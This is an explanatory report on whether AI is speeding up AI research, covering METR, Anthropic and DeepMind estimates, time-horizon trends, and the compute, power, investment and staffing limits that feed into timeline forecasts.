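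Some of the reported gains come from tasks on which AI does unusually well. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which each new Claude model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A 52-fold gain on Anthropic's real training runs would equal almost three years of growth in training compute at a rate of fourfold per year. The test code presumably had far more room for improvement than code the company's engineers had already optimized.

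In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so errors in their judgment could affect the estimated trend.

This share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did 26 percent of the old work without taking any human time, people would have only the other 74 percent to do and could finish all of it about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. But if much of the work Claude leads consists of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the gain depends on how useful those experiments are. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and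 that they now try far more ideas.

Anthropic's estimates of the overall effect have been close to METR's. Its public August report put the speed-up below twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

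### Google DeepMind's steady trend

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in an October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

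DeepMind's result is consistent with a sizable contribution from AI, which may be supplying some of the growth in research effort needed to stay on trend. Suppose effort has to triple every year to keep an index on trend, but staff and experimental compute together raise it only 2.4-fold. If AI labor raises the total by another 25 percent a year, the index stays on trend. The company would see no acceleration, even though its progress would have slowed without AI.

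Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different position in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI can contribute a large share of progress without speeding up progress overall, and the situation could have changed in the intervening weeks. However, an executive's view of the causes is weaker evidence of a speed-up than a measured trend.

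DeepMind and Anthropic could also both be right about their own companies. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its earlier progress may have been slower. Each company also chooses which tests go into its index. METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers falls between a steady trend and Anthropic's 1.9, which is consistent with stronger acceleration at Anthropic than elsewhere. To settle this, someone would have to compare both companies' internal models on the same tests.

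### Checkable tasks and judgment

A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models from several companies. It reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

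The same update included tasks that depend more on judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But a model that can carry out a long programming project may still be poor at deciding which project is worth doing, in which case faster coding helps less.

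The new doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month average for 2019 to 2025, but only about 1.2 times as fast as the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used for the period since 2023. These figures come from different sets of tasks and overlapping periods, which could hide part of a recent change. Still, much of the acceleration in time horizons seems to have come before AI systems could do a large share of research, so AI labor cannot explain that part.

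In-house measurements suggest that benchmark tasks exaggerate what AI can do unaided in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons implied by models' ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from extrapolating METR's trend.

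The size of this gap depends on which tasks employees give to AI and what they count as success, so the slow growth is the more important finding. But even the slow growth could be misleading if employees gave the models harder tasks as the models improved.

### Effort, easier gains and compute

Progress can speed up because of more research effort, gains that are easier to find, or more compute. METR's finding on training compute makes more compute an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. But DeepMind cited more compute as one reason for Argon's above-trend score, so the cause may differ between companies.

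Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments or for running AI systems that do research. Running those systems is part of the AI effort that METR was trying to measure, but if experimental compute grew faster than before, some of the apparent effect of AI would come from buying more chips.

Extra human effort could also explain some of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI let people try many more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused, so METR's 80 percent figure is a judgment based on disputed evidence.

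Reinforcement learning may have made progress easier, because companies could at first expand it cheaply. This would make a capability index built largely from tasks with checkable answers rise faster, even without more research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the measured acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

Benchmarks without this advantage would help separate the two explanations, but few have long records. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a moderate change.

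The two explanations also imply different futures. If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, progress should slow as companies use up the cheap increases in compute. If AI labor caused it, progress could stay fast or speed up further as models improve, unless experiments or harder ideas limit what the extra labor can achieve. METR's evidence for a lasting change covers only about a year after October 2025, which is too short to distinguish between the two explanations with much confidence.

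### Davidson's three stages

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, AI progress might not be able to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines this by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labor, the labor raises total research effort, and the effort produces better models.

Davidson's largest revision was to the estimate of the labor that better models provide. A moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large increase in quality-adjusted AI research labor. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining progress requires each extra ECI point to raise total effort by 15 percent. The recent increase bears on whether this is now happening, but a large gain in labor alone would not be enough, because the threshold is for total effort.

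The effect of that labor on total research effort depends on how far it can make up for limited compute. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labor makes almost no difference. The speed-up does not rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson has always considered more plausible.

Whether the evidence rules out a moderate bottleneck depends on which of METR's ratios is right. If labor and compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double research effort. In the earlier example, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI required algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ = 1, this would rule out a σ of 0.5 and require at least about 0.58. But if the total acceleration was only 1.4-fold and AI caused 80 percent of it,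 algorithmic progress would need to be only 1.7 times as fast, which is still possible at a σ of 0.5.

Davidson's view of the last stage, from research effort to better models, changed only a little. Reinforcement learning allowed the same effort to produce more progress than Davidson had expected. If AI labor caused most of the acceleration, though, reinforcement learning explains less of it. Someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI labor has had much effect should instead conclude that research effort has become more productive.

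Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson is still uncertain about the acceleration, and less confident in it than Lifland and colleagues. Davidson estimates that even without it, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

The effect of holding compute fixed is the hardest part of the loop to judge from these observations. METR found that training compute was still growing, although its growth had not sped up. Davidson points out that some new methods may work only at larger scales, so algorithmic progress could slow sharply if training runs stopped getting bigger. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which counts against this, but no company in these studies had stopped adding compute.

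## Forecasts for slower growth in compute and staff

To predict how AI would progress if compute and staff grew more slowly, forecasters need a projected path for each input and a rule for predicting capability from those inputs. Under the rule, a slowdown usually lowers predicted capability in two ways, by slowing the growth of training compute and by reducing gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### Why halving compute growth halves progress

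Whitfill and colleagues use a simple version of this rule. They treat the time horizon as a power of effective compute, a relationship they tested on the Llama and Qwen models. Algorithmic efficiency follows the law of motion, with experimental compute as the only research input. They also assume that companies keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so both grow at the same rate, g. On the steady path, efficiency grows at r times that rate, which gives

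growth rate of the time horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Since γ and r are constants, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.454 and compute grows fourfold a year. Efficiency then also grows fourfold, effective compute grows 16-fold and the time horizon doubles every 6.6 months. If compute only doubles each year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, efficiency also doubles, effective compute grows fourfold and the horizon takes 13.2 months to double.

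Whitfill and colleagues divide the past growth rate of OpenAI's time horizons by the past growth rate of its research compute, then apply this ratio to future compute growth. The forecast therefore doesn't need separate estimates of r and γ. The ratio already includes the effect of rising difficulty, provided that r does not change.

Adding human researchers would do little to offset slower compute growth. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. Staff affects only algorithmic efficiency and has grown much more slowly than compute. Even if staff grew 2.4-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon would still fall by about 40 percent.

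The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute growth changes. In the law of motion with λ = 1, half the adjustment takes about six months if research effort quadruples each year, one year if it doubles, and three years if it grows by 25 percent. In a severe slowdown, the forecast would therefore show progress slowing too early.

### The forecast from OpenAI's projection

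Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030. They assumed spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and the computing power a dollar buys would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

If compute and staff grow more slowly, AI systems are forecast to reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast delay is seven years.

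A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If progress falls to a third of its old pace at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due in mid-2028 arrives one year late, and one that was due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late. AI systems reach any given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so the slowdown delays the 80 percent milestone more.

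The delays are even longer if each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the last. Whitfill and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the Llama and Qwen data. When they included this effect in the forecast, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven.

### What has happened since

Experimental compute is the only research input in the main model, so adding researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up progress. The model therefore assumes that self-sustaining acceleration cannot happen on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins.

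Davidson argues that extra research labor has already produced a roughly twofold speed-up without compute becoming a bottleneck. If that is right, the forecast overstates how much a compute slowdown would slow AI progress, even if that progress never becomes self-sustaining.

Time horizons have also grown much faster since the forecast came out in November 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with the seven-month average that Whitfill and colleagues used. If the earlier relationship between compute and horizons still held, compute would have had to grow about 19-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and there is no sign that it did. Reinforcement learning or AI research labor must have changed that relationship, unless the new measurements exaggerate the speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks have changed, partly because models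 could already do nearly everything in the previous set.

None of this tests what would happen if compute growth slowed, because OpenAI's projection shows no slowdown until about 2028. But it affects which milestones a slowdown could delay. The best public models can now do tasks that take people up to 27 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours, so reaching one-month tasks would take 2.6 more doublings. At the current pace, AI would reach that milestone in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Even at the old pace, it would get there around the middle of 2028.

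### Chips, power and places to build

In a 2025 podcast about the next 15 years of AI, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed why growth in training compute might slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold. Companies had been training models for longer and longer, but this would probably stop because a company that waits can start its run with better chips and algorithms, and a very long run delays turning the model into a product.

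Companies could delay the slowdown for a couple of years by using more of their chips for each run. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips at a site that had at least 100,000. Sevilla and Edelman still expected the largest run by the end of the decade to use about 10^29 calculations, 200 times as many as Grok 4 used in 2025. Reaching that size takes growth of about 2.7-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth would give a run 30 times larger. If all research compute slowed in the same way, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues use.

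Sevilla and Edelman discuss a projection in which, even with this slowdown, the economy is growing 10 percent a year by 2035. One of them says that by 2040 "my forecasting fails".

Some components that AI companies need are already scarce. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory-chip capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI companies can outbid phone makers for the other half, but that would only double their supply. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

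Electricity supply may be a tighter limit on compute. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that grid connection delays and equipment shortages limit this growth.

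As a rough calculation, if AI used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, the projection implies it would use nearly five times as much in 2030, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. If chips also performed 1.4 times as many calculations per unit of energy each year, total computation would not quite double each year. New AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so companies would have to find more power or improve efficiency faster to keep up that pace.

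Local opposition is also delaying or stopping data center projects. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts the value of projects delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates $64 billion in halted investment.

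These figures total $262 billion. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports a similar total, at least $260 billion, as canceled. But at least some of the projects in the quarterly figures were only delayed, so the amount permanently lost may be smaller.

The political risk grew after the midterm elections in November. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 gigawatts of planned American capacity face new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). For comparison, 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for all the world's data centers is an average of about 114 gigawatts. Developers probably would never have built much of the threatened capacity anyway.

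EconoTimes reports that most projects planned for 2027 are already under way, but that those planned for 2028 and later are more exposed. Any resulting shortage of computing capacity would therefore begin about when growth slows in OpenAI's own projection.

### How much more companies can spend

Spending on AI infrastructure is now large compared with the whole economy. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

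These sums equal 0.6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022, 2.4 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The comparison is approximate because the companies also invest abroad and spend some of the money on warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI.

The 2027 estimate already implies a slowdown, because spending would rise 44 percent after nearly doubling in 2026. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, 44 percent more spending buys about 1.9 times as much new capacity as the year before. For new capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to nearly double every year.

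The table extends both rates from 2027, assuming, as Wachter and Wachter do, that nominal GDP grows 3 percent a year.

| Year | AI investment as a share of GDP, growing 44% a year | AI investment as a share of GDP, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 2029 | 6.6% | 13% |
| 2030 | 9.2% | 25% |

All private fixed investment in the United States, including housing and factories, is about 18 percent of GDP. If AI spending kept doubling, it would pass that level by 2030. This could happen only if AI made the economy much larger or other investment fell sharply.

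Wachter and Wachter estimate how much larger the economy might become by assuming that companies invest only what they expect to earn back. They calculate that the planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. Depending on whether similar productivity gains follow, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. An AI sector that makes up 8 percent of the economy could not support investment of 25 percent of GDP, but one that makes up 39 percent might. These scenarios depend on companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

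Investors became more doubtful about AI in the autumn of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the election results would slow data center construction.

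A long slump in share prices would affect computing capacity with a delay, because it would not cancel chips that companies have already ordered. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, which matters most for companies that rely on outside financing. Oracle, for example, set up a $50 billion financing program in February 2026 to pay for its next year of construction.

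### The supply of researchers

Leading AI companies have increased their staff much faster than the sector has gained researchers. Suppose they employ 5 percent of the sector's researchers and expand their research staff 2.4-fold a year, while the sector's total grows by 23 percent a year. They would employ every researcher in the sector after about four and a half years. Well before then, they would have to hire less suitable people or train their own researchers.

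Research staff probably grows more slowly than total staff, in which case the calculation exaggerates the problem. AI systems may also take over enough work that companies need fewer new researchers. Whether slower hiring would slow progress depends on how quickly AI takes over this work, which is the main thing AI timeline models are designed to predict.

### Research difficulty in two timeline models

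The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an influential scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model behind the scenario's timelines implicitly assumed that research was not getting harder, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

The law of motion implies a much smaller benefit. Suppose λ = β = 1, efficiency triples every year, and AI permanently doubles research effort. Growth doubles at first but then returns to its old rate as ideas become harder to find. In the long run, efficiency is twice as high as it would have been, which puts the company only about seven and a half months ahead.

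The AI Futures Project corrected this mistake in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). With median parameters, the new model predicts that AI will first greatly outperform human programmers in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model predicted. Accounting for rising difficulty and assuming smaller speed-ups from early AI systems together added about two years. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff added another year, and counting experimental compute as an input added one more. Other parameter changes accounted for the rest.

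In the new model, research effort depends on the number of experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. Once AI has automated all the research, progress can accelerate without more compute if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste improves too slowly for this, and if nothing else improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

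METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. It keeps the law of motion but defines research effort as

R = (L / (1 − f))^a · C^z

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labor available for each one left. The exponents a and z describe how strongly labor and compute affect research, and together they correspond to λ.

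METR assumes that λ is between 0.8 and 1 and β is between 0.3 and 1, so r could be from 0.8 to 3.3. The exponent on labor, a, is small, which limits the effect of automation. If a is 0.2, automating 99 percent of tasks multiplies labor on the remaining tasks by 100 but raises research effort only 2.5-fold. Growth in compute therefore remains important even after AI automates most research tasks.

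In the model, growth in both inputs slows. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, doubles in 2030, and grows more slowly each year after that. Even so, in the median simulation AI can do 99 percent of AI research in 2032, because much of the automation happens before that growth slows.

The two assumptions that delay this date the most are a high β and little additional automation from each gain in effective compute. But a β of 0.9 moves the median only to about 2034. Kwa concludes that superhuman AI researchers would arrive after 2036 only if there were a deliberate slowdown or a real barrier to progress. A barrier would mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources.

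These dates depend on parameters that METR describes as educated guesses. Kwa also points out that nobody can properly test the model on earlier data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

The original AI Futures Model predicts automation from the time horizon, and Kwa notes that one assumption about how the horizon's growth changes can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's version avoids this problem by using effective compute directly, but it leaves out research taste and assumes AI never does all of the research, so it is less suited to predicting what happens after automation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

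Both models take future compute as given. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead calculates how much a society would choose to invest. Investment pays for more effective compute, which automates more work, and the extra output can fund further investment. Poor returns can therefore slow the growth of compute, and high returns can prevent a slowdown. But the model assumes that a planner makes these decisions for everyone's benefit, so it is a poor guide to how nervous stock market investors would behave.

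### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

In 2022, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that compute could not keep growing at its recent rate and that the slowdown might already have begun. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the congestion that very large models caused in data traffic between processors. CSET considered it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to maintain the trend.

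By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a prominent model from 2012, an increase of about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so growth hardly slowed. CSET's warning looks more accurate if recent growth is compared with OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11-fold a year, a pace developers have not kept up.

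The three obstacles were real, but companies were willing to spend far more than before to overcome them. CSET expected algorithms and hardware to become more important as growth in compute slowed. Both did improve quickly, but compute kept growing too.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated inputs or progress too. Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than expected, and the AI Futures Project says updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly, but time horizons grew faster in 2026.

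Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By August 2026, the group had not updated its projections of these inputs since December 2025, and one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had come to expect more capital spending. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, this will happen before most of the constraints on new data centers take effect.

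Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In August, the group estimated that progress had been only about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, but that scenario was unusually aggressive. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups had underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

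This record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that compute growth will slow next year. It is weaker evidence that growth can continue for another decade, because companies have much less room to increase their spending than they did when CSET gave its warning. In 2022, spending by the five largest investors could have doubled almost five times before it equaled all US private fixed investment. After the increase expected for 2027, it could double fewer than two and a half times.
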